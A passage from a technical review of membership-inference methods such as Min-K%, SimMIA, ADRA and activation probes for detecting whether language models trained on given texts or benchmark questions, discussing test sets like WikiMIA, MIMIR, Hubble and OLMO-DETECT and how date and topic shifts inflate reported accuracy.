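| 32 words | 0.672 | 0.775 | 0.717 | 0.852 |
| 64 words | 0.654 | 0.801 | 0.731 | 0.857 |
| 128 words | 0.716 | 0.794 | 0.722 | 0.844 |

SimMIA does surprisingly well for a method that sees only text, but its comparison with Min-K% is uneven because SimMIA also had examples of known non-members. ReCaLL, an earlier method, uses non-members in a similar way but works with the probabilities the model assigns to the supplied text. It outscored SimMIA by 5 to 14 points, which is a fairer estimate of how much the probabilities help. On an easier version of MIMIR than the one Zhang, Sun and colleagues used, Min-K% averaged 0.700 to 0.737 depending on the model, and SimMIA with partial credit averaged 0.690 to 0.707.

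SimMIA's accuracy depends heavily on which non-members are placed in front of the text being tested. On 64-word excerpts with Pythia-6.9B, its AUC was 0.754 when the non-members came from WikiMIA itself, but 0.497, no better than guessing, when they were Wikipedia articles from MIMIR. WikiMIA's non-members are all about recent events, so SimMIA may partly be measuring how much a text resembles other recent articles rather than whether the model trained on it.

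Yi and Li also built a newer test set, with Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016 as members and events from 2025 as non-members. To save money, they took only 10 samples per word. SimMIA with partial credit reached an AUC of 0.867 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 0.754 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.757 for GPT-5-Chat. There are no Min-K% scores for these models, but both methods can be run on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model, where SimMIA had the higher AUC, 0.749 against 0.568. At a false-positive rate of 5%, however, SimMIA detected only 4.4% of members, about what guessing would achieve, while Min-K% detected 14.2%.

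SimMIA, which relies on sampling, works better when the auditor can also read the probabilities of the generated tokens. In Yi and Li's tests on GPT-4.1 mini, its AUC rose from 0.853 with text alone to 0.870 with the model's own tokenization, and to 0.937 when they added the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens.

### Training the model further

An auditor who has the weights can also change the model and observe how it responds. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) split each text into an opening and an ending and had the model write 32 endings. They then applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make outputs with a higher reward more likely, and rewarded endings for sharing words and phrases with the true one. After dozens of rounds, they sampled new endings and used their similarity to the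 true one as the membership score. The idea is that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model has already learned, so texts from its original training should become easier to reconstruct than unseen ones.

The model could learn the endings of non-members from the reward. To limit this risk, the method, called ADRA, compares each attempt with the true ending and seven endings from other texts, and bases the reward on the closest match, even if that is not the true ending. A variant, ADRA+, gives the true ending more influence when a probability-based score such as Min-K% already suggests that the text is a member.

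| Test set | Model | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Sampling without training | ADRA | ADRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA | Llama2-7B | 0.633 | 0.596 | 0.736 | 0.762 | 0.784 |
| WikiMIA-2024-Hard | Qwen2-7B | 0.454 | 0.506 | 0.543 | 0.591 | 0.606 |
| arXiv papers | Olmo3-7B-Instruct | 0.644 | 0.374 | 0.815 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| AIME | Tulu2-7B | 0.758 | 0.783 | 0.727 | 0.856 | 0.859 |
| Olympia Math | Tulu2-7B | 0.532 | 0.602 | 0.595 | 0.671 | 0.705 |

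WikiMIA-2024-Hard pairs older and newer versions of the same Wikipedia articles to reduce differences in date and topic. AIME and Olympia Math are sets of competition problems, and their members are the problems on which Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the model.

ADRA+ beats Min-K% in every row, by 10 to 28 points. But much of that lead comes from comparing generated endings with the true one, which needs no further training. On BookMIA, sampling from the unchanged model accounts for 10 of the 15 points. The Olympia Math result is probably the cleanest, because Yin and colleagues split the problems at random. For AIME, they used problems from 2021 to 2024 as members and those from 2025 as non-members, with only 16 of each per run.

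A simpler method, without reinforcement learning, does about as well on Olympia Math. It compares Tulu2-7B's loss on each text with that of its base model, Llama2-7B, and had an AUC of 0.703. It requires a copy of the model from before the suspected contamination, which an auditor may not have. It also did much worse than the reinforcement learning method on AIME, with an AUC of 0.678.

Yin and colleagues' most striking result comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. They trained a student model only on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which served as members, and used Gemini's solutions to the same problems as non-members. ADRA reached 0.984, against 0.557 for Min-K%. But a student that had learned DeepSeek's style would favour DeepSeek's solutions even if it had memorised none of them, so the result may have little bearing on leaked benchmark questions.

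In principle, a developer could let auditors train a closed model through a fine-tuning service. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will be unable to start training jobs.

### Reading the activations

White-box access also exposes a model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to separate members from non-members. A linear probe is a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of its inputs. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.78 on WikiMIA-2024-Hard with Qwen2-7B. Yin and colleagues tested Min-K% with the same model and dataset and got an AUC of 0.454.

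The probe has the advantage of learning from labelled examples, but it may learn a difference other than membership, such as signs that a text was written later. Dai and colleagues checked for this with a classifier that used only word frequencies and surface features of the text, and the probe did much better. This is some evidence that the probe detects membership, but activations also reflect meaning, so the probe could be using clues to the date that word counts miss.

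The advantage was much smaller on the post-training data of Tulu 3, an open model, where the two groups were not split by date. The best AUCs were about 0.55 on Aya, a set of multilingual instructions, and 0.61 on WildChat, a set of chatbot conversations. Yin and colleagues reported 0.616 and 0.528 for Min-K% on the same two sources. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Olympia Math problems, the probes showed no clear improvement, while the ordinary loss reached an AUC of 0.61.

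They also used a finer measure, comparing how well a probe could predict each next token from a layer's activations with how well the model's own output stage could. Fine-tuning improved both sets of predictions more for members than for non-members. ADRA produced a clear difference between the groups only in the output stage, where it made predictions worse for both, but less so for members. Yin and colleagues take ADRA's success as evidence that weights hold more information about the training data than outputs reveal. On this analysis, ADRA mainly changes how the model uses information it already had.

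In a last experiment, Dai and colleagues mixed 64 benchmark problems into the reinforcement learning of Qwen2-7B, without training it on the written solutions. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. After two passes, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.500 on the reference solutions, compared with 0.916 after two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on those solutions. The model's activations also barely differed between members and non-members.

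The model's answers did show a gap between members and held-out problems. With training, its accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the 64 members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on 64 held-out problems. The resulting 8.2-point gap is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.9). An auditor could measure it with black-box access alone, but without the accuracies from before training, it would be hard to rule out that the held-out problems were harder.

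## First tests: Wikipedia events and planted benchmark questions

Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on texts known to be in or out of a model's training data. They inferred from dates which Wikipedia articles a model could have seen, and they planted benchmark questions in a model's training data.

### Old and new Wikipedia events

WikiMIA relies on the fact that a model cannot have trained on an article about an event that happened after its training. Shi and colleagues set the cutoff at 1 January 2023 and collected Wikipedia articles about events that were created after that date. They included only events because a new page about a historical figure, for example, may repeat text that has been online for years. After removing pages with little prose, such as those titled "List of …" or "Timeline of …", they had 394 non-members. For members, they drew 394 event articles at random from pages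 created before 2017, assuming that later models had trained on a copy of Wikipedia.

Shi and colleagues give Hurricane Ana, which threatened Hawaii in 2014, as an example of a member, and a Swedish party's leadership election in February 2023 as an example of a non-member. The two groups therefore differ in date as well as in whether the model saw them in training, and the difference in date may explain some of the gap in their scores.

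The assumption about members is fairly safe for LLaMA, at least. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, lists copies of Wikipedia from the summer of 2022 among the training sources. Meta trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens, using Wikipedia about 2.45 times but most other text only once. The repetition probably makes WikiMIA's members somewhat easier to detect than an ordinary web page.

Shi and colleagues cut the articles into excerpts of 32, 64, 128 and 256 words. The download page, Hugging Face's *WikiMIA* (2023), lists about 1,650 excerpts. One excerpt of each length from all 788 articles would make 3,152, so presumably many articles were too short for the longer excerpts.

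They compared Min-K% with five other scores, including perplexity. Another, zlib, compares the model's loss on a text with the size of the text after a standard program has compressed it, as a rough correction for repetitive or simple wording. A third compares the model's perplexity with that of a smaller model trained on the same data. On the original excerpts, the AUCs were:

| Model | Perplexity | Zlib | Smaller model | Min-K% |
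|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| OPT-66B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The paper's headline result is an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K%, against 0.67 for perplexity, the best of the other scores. This is a relative improvement of 7.4%, the figure the paper gives, and an absolute difference of about 0.05. The averages also include a second set of excerpts that ChatGPT had reworded, on which zlib did much worse. On the original wording, zlib is the closest competitor, and Min-K% leads it by just under 0.03. At a false-positive rate of 5%, Min-K% found an average of 20.0% of the members in their original wording and zlib found 20.3%, according to the paper's appendix.

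On 128-word excerpts, detection AUC rose with size across LLaMA models of 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, probably because larger models memorise more. The trend did not hold across model families. The AUC was lower for OPT-66B than for GPT-NeoX-20B, even though OPT-66B has more than three times as many parameters.

Longer excerpts also gave higher AUCs. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because a longer text contains more that the model has memorised. The score for a longer text also depends less on one or two words. But only the longer articles had enough text for 256-word excerpts, so the set of articles changed along with the excerpt length.

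WikiMIA has remained a standard test despite the difference in dates. In January 2026, *Gap-K%* still used it as one of its two benchmarks.

### Benchmark questions planted in LLaMA's training data

The planted-contamination experiment avoids the problem with dates because its members and non-members come from the same datasets. Shi and colleagues used BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), IMDB (film reviews to classify as positive or negative) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They inserted 200 items from each at random positions in text from RedPajama, a public pretraining corpus, and held back another 200 from each as non-members. The mixture had 27 million tokens, about 0.1% of them from the benchmarks.

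They then took LLaMA 7B, which Meta had already pretrained, and trained it on this mixture for one epoch, meaning a single pass. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, stayed at 0.0001 throughout. Afterwards, they scored the 400 items from each dataset:

| Dataset | AUC, perplexity | AUC, Min-K% | Members found at 5% false positives, perplexity | Members found at 5% false positives, Min-K% |
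|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.89 | 0.91 | 52% | 55% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% | 23% |
| IMDB | 0.97 | 0.98 | 74% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.71 | 0.74 | 17% | 21% |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.86 | 42% | 46% |

Min-K% did far better on the planted benchmark questions than on Wikipedia, but so did perplexity. Perplexity alone reaches an average AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.50 for guessing, and using only the least likely tokens adds 0.02. With 200 texts in each group, an AUC near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the gain. The gain is probably real, because both methods scored the same texts and Min-K% came out ahead on all four datasets, but it is very small for the feature that distinguishes the method.

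At the stricter threshold, the average gain is about 4 percentage points, most of it from IMDB. Shi and colleagues report this as a 12.2% improvement over the best baseline, but the figures in their table work out to about 9%.

All four datasets were public before Meta trained LLaMA, which is a weakness of the design. The held-out items were missing from the 27 million tokens but may have been in the original pretraining data. If so, the two groups were more alike, which probably made detection harder.

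Shi and colleagues also measured how accurately the model answered planted and held-out items. On TruthfulQA, where detection was weakest, it got 56% of the planted items right and 33% of the held-out ones. On IMDB, where detection was nearly perfect, it got 89% and 90%. Film reviews were probably easy to detect because they are long and give the model plenty of text to memorise, while accuracy didn't improve because the model could already classify most of them correctly. In this experiment, the AUC was a poor guide to how much contamination had raised the benchmark score.

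### Learning rate, repetition and corpus size

Shi and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect that the details of training would affect detection. They cite earlier proofs of an upper limit on how much a model's outputs can differ between a training example and an unseen example from the same source. This limit rises in proportion to the learning rate and to the number of times the example occurs, and falls as the dataset grows. Detection must be hard when the limit is low, but it can also be hard when the limit is high, so experiments were needed to test each factor's effect.

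The learning rate had a large effect. This table adds LSAT QA, a set of questions from the American law-school admission test:

| Learning rate | BoolQ | CommonsenseQA | IMDB | LSAT QA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 0.00001 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

At the lower learning rate, each update changes the weights less, so training on an item raises the probability of its tokens less. Averaged over the five datasets, the model's accuracy advantage on planted items over held-out items also fell, from 11 points at the higher rate to 4 at the lower. The contamination that Min-K% missed at the lower rate therefore mattered less, though 4 points is still enough to affect a comparison between models.

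To study repetition, they inserted several copies of each item, with the number drawn from a Poisson distribution, and found that the AUC rose with the number of copies. Training on each additional copy can raise the same probabilities further. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) had found a similar pattern with other membership scores. At a very low false-positive rate, a method that used a reference model detected up to 60% of sequences that occurred many times in the training data, but only 10% of those that occurred once.

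Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of corpus size. They kept the planted items fixed and varied the total from 0.17 million to 26 million tokens by adding more RedPajama text. Detection became easier as the corpus grew, although the theory predicted that it would become harder. They suggest that benchmark questions stand out more as the amount of ordinary web text increases, and that models memorise such outliers especially well.

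As a check, they repeated the test with items that resembled the rest of the corpus. They built corpora of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 news articles from August 2023, too recent for LLaMA to have seen. They treated 100 articles in each corpus as members and used another 100 from the same collection as non-members. This time the AUC fell as the corpus grew, as expected from the theory.

The news result fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others. In the smallest RedPajama mixture, benchmark items made up a much larger share of the text, so the model may have learned their general format. That would have raised the probability of held-out items too, narrowing the gap between them and the planted items. A larger mixture also means more updates. Separating these effects would require varying how unusual the items are while holding the number of updates and the share of benchmark text constant.

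### How well a short run stands in for pretraining

The experiment used about one fifty-thousandth as much text as LLaMA's pretraining. Benchmark items made up one token in a thousand, whereas a single copy of them in 1.4 trillion tokens would make up roughly one in 50 million. The measurements also came right after the model trained on the items. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that recently seen texts were noticeably easier to detect.

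In real pretraining, a model usually trains on a lot of other text after it trains on a benchmark. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured the effect of this later training on OLMo-7B, a model with public training data. They trained a partly trained version on the questions from four benchmarks, inserted four times each, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. When they resumed normal training, 87% of the increase had disappeared after 13% of the remaining run. In a much smaller model, the gap in loss between planted and held-out questions, which is closer to what Min-K% measures, shrank similarly.

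The learning rate also changes during pretraining. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the rate for Meta's largest Llama 3 model peaked at 0.00008 and then fell to a hundredth of that. The peak is close to Shi and colleagues' higher setting of 0.0001, but the final rate is far below their lower one. When an item appears near the end of such a run, less training remains to overwrite it, but each update also changes the model less. Late in training, Meta also averaged each update over 16 million tokens, so the whole planted-contamination experiment would have filled fewer than two updates. The comparison is loose because smaller models usually train at higher rates and with smaller batches.

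A much closer test came two years later. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models from scratch with benchmark items planted throughout pretraining. They randomly assigned each item to appear between 0 and 256 times and first removed matching documents from the rest of the corpus. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. On MMLU, with the items planted zero times as non-members, the AUCs were:

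| Copies of each member | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.628 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.857 | 0.854 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 |

Min-K% could barely detect an item seen once. It needed 16 copies to reach the detection level that Shi and colleagues had reached with one, although the benchmarks were different. The small advantage from using only the least likely tokens also disappeared, since Min-K% and the ordinary loss differed by at most 0.003. Min-K%++ did clearly better at up to 16 copies.

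As on Wikipedia, Min-K% worked better on larger models. With 16 copies, its AUC was 0.854 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.575 for the 1-billion-parameter model. Corpus size, however, had the opposite effect from the one in the RedPajama experiment. When Wei and colleagues planted the same material in 100 billion and in 500 billion tokens, the model trained on the larger corpus memorised it less on nearly every task. Bordt and colleagues found that with enough training text, 12 copies of a benchmark question no longer raised accuracy measurably. So the rise that Shi and colleagues saw up to 26 million tokens probably doesn't continue to the scale of pretraining.

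A stronger method might detect some of what Min-K% misses, but there seem to be limits. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) applied one of the strongest known attacks, which trains many reference models, to models of up to 1 billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

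Min-K% is more likely to detect a benchmark that appears many times in the training corpus, as a popular one may if many websites reproduce it. But developers often remove duplicates before training, and an outside auditor seldom knows how many copies remain. Even 16 copies would probably leave a weaker trace in a model like Llama 3 than in the largest Hubble model, because Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many.

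## When seen and unseen texts differ in date or topic

Text about recent events is usually harder for a language model to predict than text about older events, even if the model trained on neither. Suppose a model trained on news reports about Hurricane Ana in 2014 but not on the Wikipedia article about it. "Ana" will still be fairly likely after "Hurricane", so the unseen article may get a high Min-K% score. An article about an election held after the model's training ended names candidates who were absent from its training data, and those unlikely names lower the article's score.

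All the members in WikiMIA are older than the non-members, so a method could get a good AUC just by detecting a text's age. Researchers call such a difference between the two groups a distribution shift. It can involve topic or style as well as date.

### Removing the difference in dates

One way to check is to run Min-K% on members and non-members from the same period. Duan and colleagues did this with the Pile, a public training corpus whose creators had set part of it aside as test data. The Pythia models were trained on the rest. Duan and colleagues drew 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven sources in the Pile, chose texts of at least 100 words, cut them to at most 200, and published the result as MIMIR. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) attributes MIMIR's lack of a large distribution shift to the random shuffling that decided which texts the models would train on.

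For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUCs on five of the sources were:

| Source | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%, low-overlap non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.644 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.521 | 0.578 |
| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.734 |
| PubMed Central papers | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.792 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.683 | 0.890 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment, described below. In the ordinary test, Min-K% performs close to chance on every source except code. It scored 0.495 and 0.533 on the two remaining sources, and 0.521 on a larger sample from the whole Pile.

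Duan and colleagues then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created between August 2023 and January 2024. The Pile's copy of Wikipedia dates from before March 2020, so the two groups were now more than three years apart. For the same model, the AUC of Min-K% rose from 0.517 to 0.719, almost exactly the average of 0.72 that Shi, Ajith and colleagues had reported on WikiMIA.

The match doesn't prove that dates explain the whole WikiMIA result. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the original test and call the comparison inconclusive. But their shift was, if anything, milder than WikiMIA's, because an article created in 2023 may be about an old subject, while WikiMIA's non-members all describe new events.

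They also tried arXiv papers, with members from before July 2020. The AUC they cite was 0.723 with non-members from August 2020 and 0.795 with non-members from June 2023. Even 0.723 is far above the result for the random split, although the newest members were only weeks older than the August 2020 non-members. Most members would have been much older, since they came from many years of papers and the non-members came from a single month.

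The most worrying result for an auditor is that a threshold chosen using one set of non-members can produce far more false positives on another. Duan and colleagues chose a Min-K% threshold that flagged 5% of the new Wikipedia articles, then applied it to non-members from the Pile's own test data, where it flagged 24.3%. A threshold set for 1% false positives on the new articles flagged 10.3% of the Pile non-members.

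### How filtering can create a shift

Part of the explanation is how much wording a text shares with the training data. Duan and colleagues measured the share of each non-member's seven-word sequences that also occur in the Pile's training data. A sequence like "was born and raised in New York" could come from thousands of articles. The average was about a third for held-out Wikipedia articles (the paper gives 32.5% in one place and 39.3% in another) and 13.9% for the new articles.

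This overlap makes membership less clear-cut. The model may have trained on many of a held-out article's exact phrases without ever training on the article. In GitHub code, the overlap averaged 76.9%.

To see how much overlap matters, they kept only the held-out texts with an overlap of 20% or less and ran the test again (last column of the table). On PubMed Central papers, the AUC of Min-K% rose from 0.512 to 0.792, although the model and its training were unchanged. The AUC rose because the remaining held-out texts were less like anything in the corpus and therefore harder for the model to predict.

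Removing every non-member that resembles the training data therefore makes detection look easier than it is. MIMIR has a mild version of this problem, because it excluded non-members that shared more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data. Code is full of copyright notices and standard function definitions, so this rule left mostly unusual files among the non-members. Duan and colleagues think this explains why GitHub was the exception.

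### Guessing without the model

A blind baseline is a classifier that guesses membership from the text alone, without using the language model, so it can succeed only if the two groups of texts differ. A common choice is a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. It learns from labelled examples which words are more common in members. On a set like WikiMIA, it could learn that "2023" is a sign of a non-member.

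In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed that simple blind classifiers, which never look at the model, could reliably separate members from non-members in the test sets then in use, including WikiMIA. They concluded that the best published methods may extract no real information about membership, and that nobody should rely on them to detect copyrighted training data.

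A high score from a blind baseline shows that a test contains clues to date or topic, but it can't show whether Min-K% used those clues or how much else it detected. MIMIR gives better evidence on this because it removes most of the clues, and Min-K%'s AUC there is barely above 0.5. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) also attributes most apparent successes to shortcuts in the test sets, but argues that the method can work when an auditor combines scores from many documents.

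Differences in topic cause the same problem. Fu and colleagues first compared seen and unseen texts from the same source, applying Min-K% to the least likely 5, 15 and 25% of tokens. For each model, they report the sources with the lowest and highest average AUC across all the methods they tried. On these sources, the AUC of Min-K% ranged from 0.485 to 0.514 for Pythia-6.9B, and from 0.493 to 0.540 for OLMo 2 7B.

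They then paired seen texts from one source with unseen texts from another, using perplexity as the score. The AUC was high when the seen texts came from an easily predicted source and the unseen ones from a harder source, and low when they reversed the pairing. Perplexity depended far more on the source than on whether the model had trained on the text. For Pythia-6.9B, arXiv papers had an average perplexity of 7.9 if seen and 8.0 if unseen, while YouTube subtitles averaged 13.2 if seen and 12.7 if unseen. Other scores followed a similar pattern.

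An auditor who compared benchmark questions with recent news articles would mostly learn which kind of text is easier to predict. Even a comparison with old exam questions could mislead if those questions were harder or in a different format.

Min-K% doesn't always fail on random splits, however. Fu and colleagues also tested fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning uses much smaller datasets and often repeats them. Min-K% reached about 0.93 on one medical dataset and stayed between 0.47 and 0.53 on another. On the first, average perplexity was 1.4 for seen texts and 3.0 for unseen ones, so the model had learned the seen texts very closely.

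It is also possible that pretraining leaves traces that Min-K% is too crude to find. Hayes and Shumailov describe as brittle the weaker attacks that avoid training reference models. They had to train reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text to find a signal with their stronger attack, and few auditors could do that for a large commercial model.

### A test with matched texts

*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test so far. It uses the OLMo 2 models, whose developers published the data from every stage of training. The test covers pretraining, mid-training and post-training. Mid-training is a shorter stage in which developers train on a smaller, higher-quality dataset while lowering the learning rate. The test has nine sources, each with about 217,000 tokens of member text and as many of non-member text.

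Shi, Xiang and colleagues first collected candidate non-members from the same sources as the training data, using either official test splits or material that OLMo's developers had left out. They then searched the full training corpus for every 13-word sequence in each text and kept the text only if fewer than 20% of its sequences occurred there. The average for the texts they kept was 5.3%.

Next they looked for members that matched the non-members. Where the developers had selected texts by quality, the team took members from just above the cutoff and non-members from just below it. For general web pages, the two groups' average quality scores were 0.01811 and 0.01809. The team also matched dates where they were available, and the average dates of the two groups of academic papers were one day apart.

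They matched vocabulary on every source by comparing how often each token occurred in the two groups. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p(v) log₂(p(v) / m(v)) + ½ Σ q(v) log₂(q(v) / m(v))

Here p(v) and q(v) are the shares of token v in the members and non-members, and m(v) is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the groups have no tokens in common. A program started from a random set of members and tried up to 10 million swaps, each replacing one member with another text from the training data. It accepted swaps that brought the vocabulary and dates closer to those of the non-members, and occasionally one that made the match worse, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution.

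As a final check, a bag-of-words classifier trained on each source had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52, with an average of 0.50, so word counts alone barely distinguished seen from unseen texts.

The check uses a classifier that ignores word order, so it can't detect a difference in stock phrases caused by the 13-word filter. That filter removed non-members that shared many phrases with the corpus, but it was not applied to members. Similar filtering raised the AUCs in Duan and colleagues' experiment. The matching probably removes some of this bias, but the results below may still slightly overstate the methods' performance.

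### Min-K% on the matched texts

Averaged over four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the AUCs were:

| Method | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| DC-PDD | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

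Zlib ranked first among 15 methods that need no labelled examples, but it found only 28% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. Selecting the least likely tokens made almost no difference here, as Min-K% beat perplexity by 0.01 and both had 95% confidence intervals of 0.64 to 0.67.

On average, Min-K% did only a little better on pretraining data than on MIMIR, but its score varied by type of text. It scored 0.61 on general web pages and 0.50 on academic papers.

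Min-K%++ lost the large advantage it had on WikiMIA and scored ten points below Min-K%. Shi, Xiang and colleagues suggest that comparing each token with its alternatives removes part of the membership signal. This can't be true in general, because Min-K%++ clearly beat Min-K% on the benchmark questions planted in the Hubble models. Unlike the Hubble models, the OLMo 2 models in this test had been through instruction tuning, which changes how a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. That could make a score based on the whole spread less reliable, though nobody has tested this explanation in this case.

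Labelled examples did not help much either. The best method trained on known members and non-members from the same source also reached 0.68, and it fell to 0.61 when the examples came from other sources. An auditor therefore can't easily make up for a weak score by training a classifier on texts from other sources.

### What happens without the matching

Shi, Xiang and colleagues also built a version of the test that kept the same non-members but drew the members at random from the training data, matching only the number of texts and tokens. They could do this for seven of the nine sources.

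Removing the matching changed Min-K%'s results most on OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages about mathematics, where its AUC rose by 0.23. With matching, its AUC was about 0.60 for the two smaller models, so the rise made a weak method look strong. Without matching, the members were on average eight years older than the non-members, and the difference in vocabulary was three times as large as with matching.

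Distribution shift doesn't always raise a method's AUC, however. Across the seven sources, the AUC of Min-K% rose significantly on two, fell significantly on one and showed no clear change on four. On OpenWebMath, the AUC of perplexity rose by 0.29 while that of zlib fell by 0.31. No standard correction exists for results from unmatched tests such as WikiMIA, and these results may not even rank the methods correctly.

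### Why GSM8K is so easy to detect

The high mid-training average in the table depends on one benchmark, GSM8K. The only other mid-training source in this test is the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The GSM8K members are problems from its official training split, which OLMo's developers used openly, and the non-members come from its test split.

On GSM8K, the five best methods, including Min-K%, averaged an AUC of 0.87 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 0.97 for the 32-billion-parameter one. On the newer OLMo 3 models, the averages were 0.97 and 0.99, and all five methods scored between 0.95 and 1.00. These are the best results for Min-K% on real benchmark items without planted copies. Distribution shift is unlikely to explain them, because the two splits belong to the same dataset and the bag-of-words classifier scored only 0.52.

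Repetition explains some of it. The developers repeated the GSM8K problems more often for the larger models. They also ran mid-training several times for all but the smallest model and averaged the resulting weights. Counting every run, the copies of each problem compare with the Min-K% results as follows:

| OLMo 2 model | Copies in mid-training | Min-K%, pretraining data | Min-K%, mid-training data |
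|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 7B | 3 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 13B | 10 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 32B | 10 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The mid-training figures are averages over GSM8K and Stack Exchange, and the more successful methods scored about 0.61 on Stack Exchange. If Min-K% scored about the same on Stack Exchange, its AUC on GSM8K alone would be roughly 0.7 for the smallest model, 0.85 for the next and close to 1.0 for the two largest. The AUC rises with the number of copies and levels off when that number does. Repetition may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of model size. The copy counts slightly overstate the repetition, since no single run included more than four copies.

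Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the developers repeated the Stack Exchange texts exactly as often. The comparison across sources looks like this, with AUCs averaged over all four models and the eight methods that scored at least 0.60 overall:

| Source | Average copies per text | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.00 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K, reinforcement learning prompts | 1.25 | 0.90 |
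| MATH, reinforcement learning prompts | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| Stack Overflow | 6.00 | 0.61 |
| Mathematics Stack Exchange | 6.00 | 0.61 |
| General web pages | 9.00 | 0.62 |
| OpenWebMath | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Shi, Xiang and colleagues conclude that purpose-built maths datasets are easier to detect than other text, and that the number of copies does not explain the difference. Mathematical content alone does not explain it either, since web pages and forum posts about maths were hard to detect.

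The second row is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it looks. Each prompt is a GSM8K training problem preceded by eight worked examples, and the count of 1.25 covers only texts in that form. The same problems had already appeared up to ten times in mid-training. Most of the signal probably comes from those earlier copies, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and does not train the model to predict the prompt. This fits Dai and colleagues' finding that Min-K% could not detect problems used only in reinforcement learning. The MATH prompts are stronger evidence, though other maths data in post-training may include some of the same problems.

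The uniform format of GSM8K probably also contributes. Detection depends on the gap between the average scores of members and non-members, relative to how much scores vary within each group. If the scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the gap in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 0.61 on Stack Exchange corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, and the 0.88 on GSM8K to about 1.7. Web pages differ enormously in how predictable they are, so the small rise in probability from training gets lost among them. GSM8K problems are all short stories about quantities, followed by a solution in the same style. If their scores vary less for reasons unrelated to training, the same rise stands out more. This would fit the results, but confirming it would require comparing the spread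 of scores on each source.

A template therefore makes unseen questions look familiar, which produces false alarms if the auditor takes a threshold from ordinary prose. But it also makes seen and unseen questions easier to tell apart when the auditor compares them directly. A method that ignores format can fail badly. ReCaLL, which places known non-members in front of a text, had an AUC of 0.10 on GSM8K, so it ranked non-members above members in about 90% of pairs. Shi, Xiang and colleagues explain that the inserted problems acted as worked examples and made members easier to predict, whereas ReCaLL relies on them making members harder to predict.

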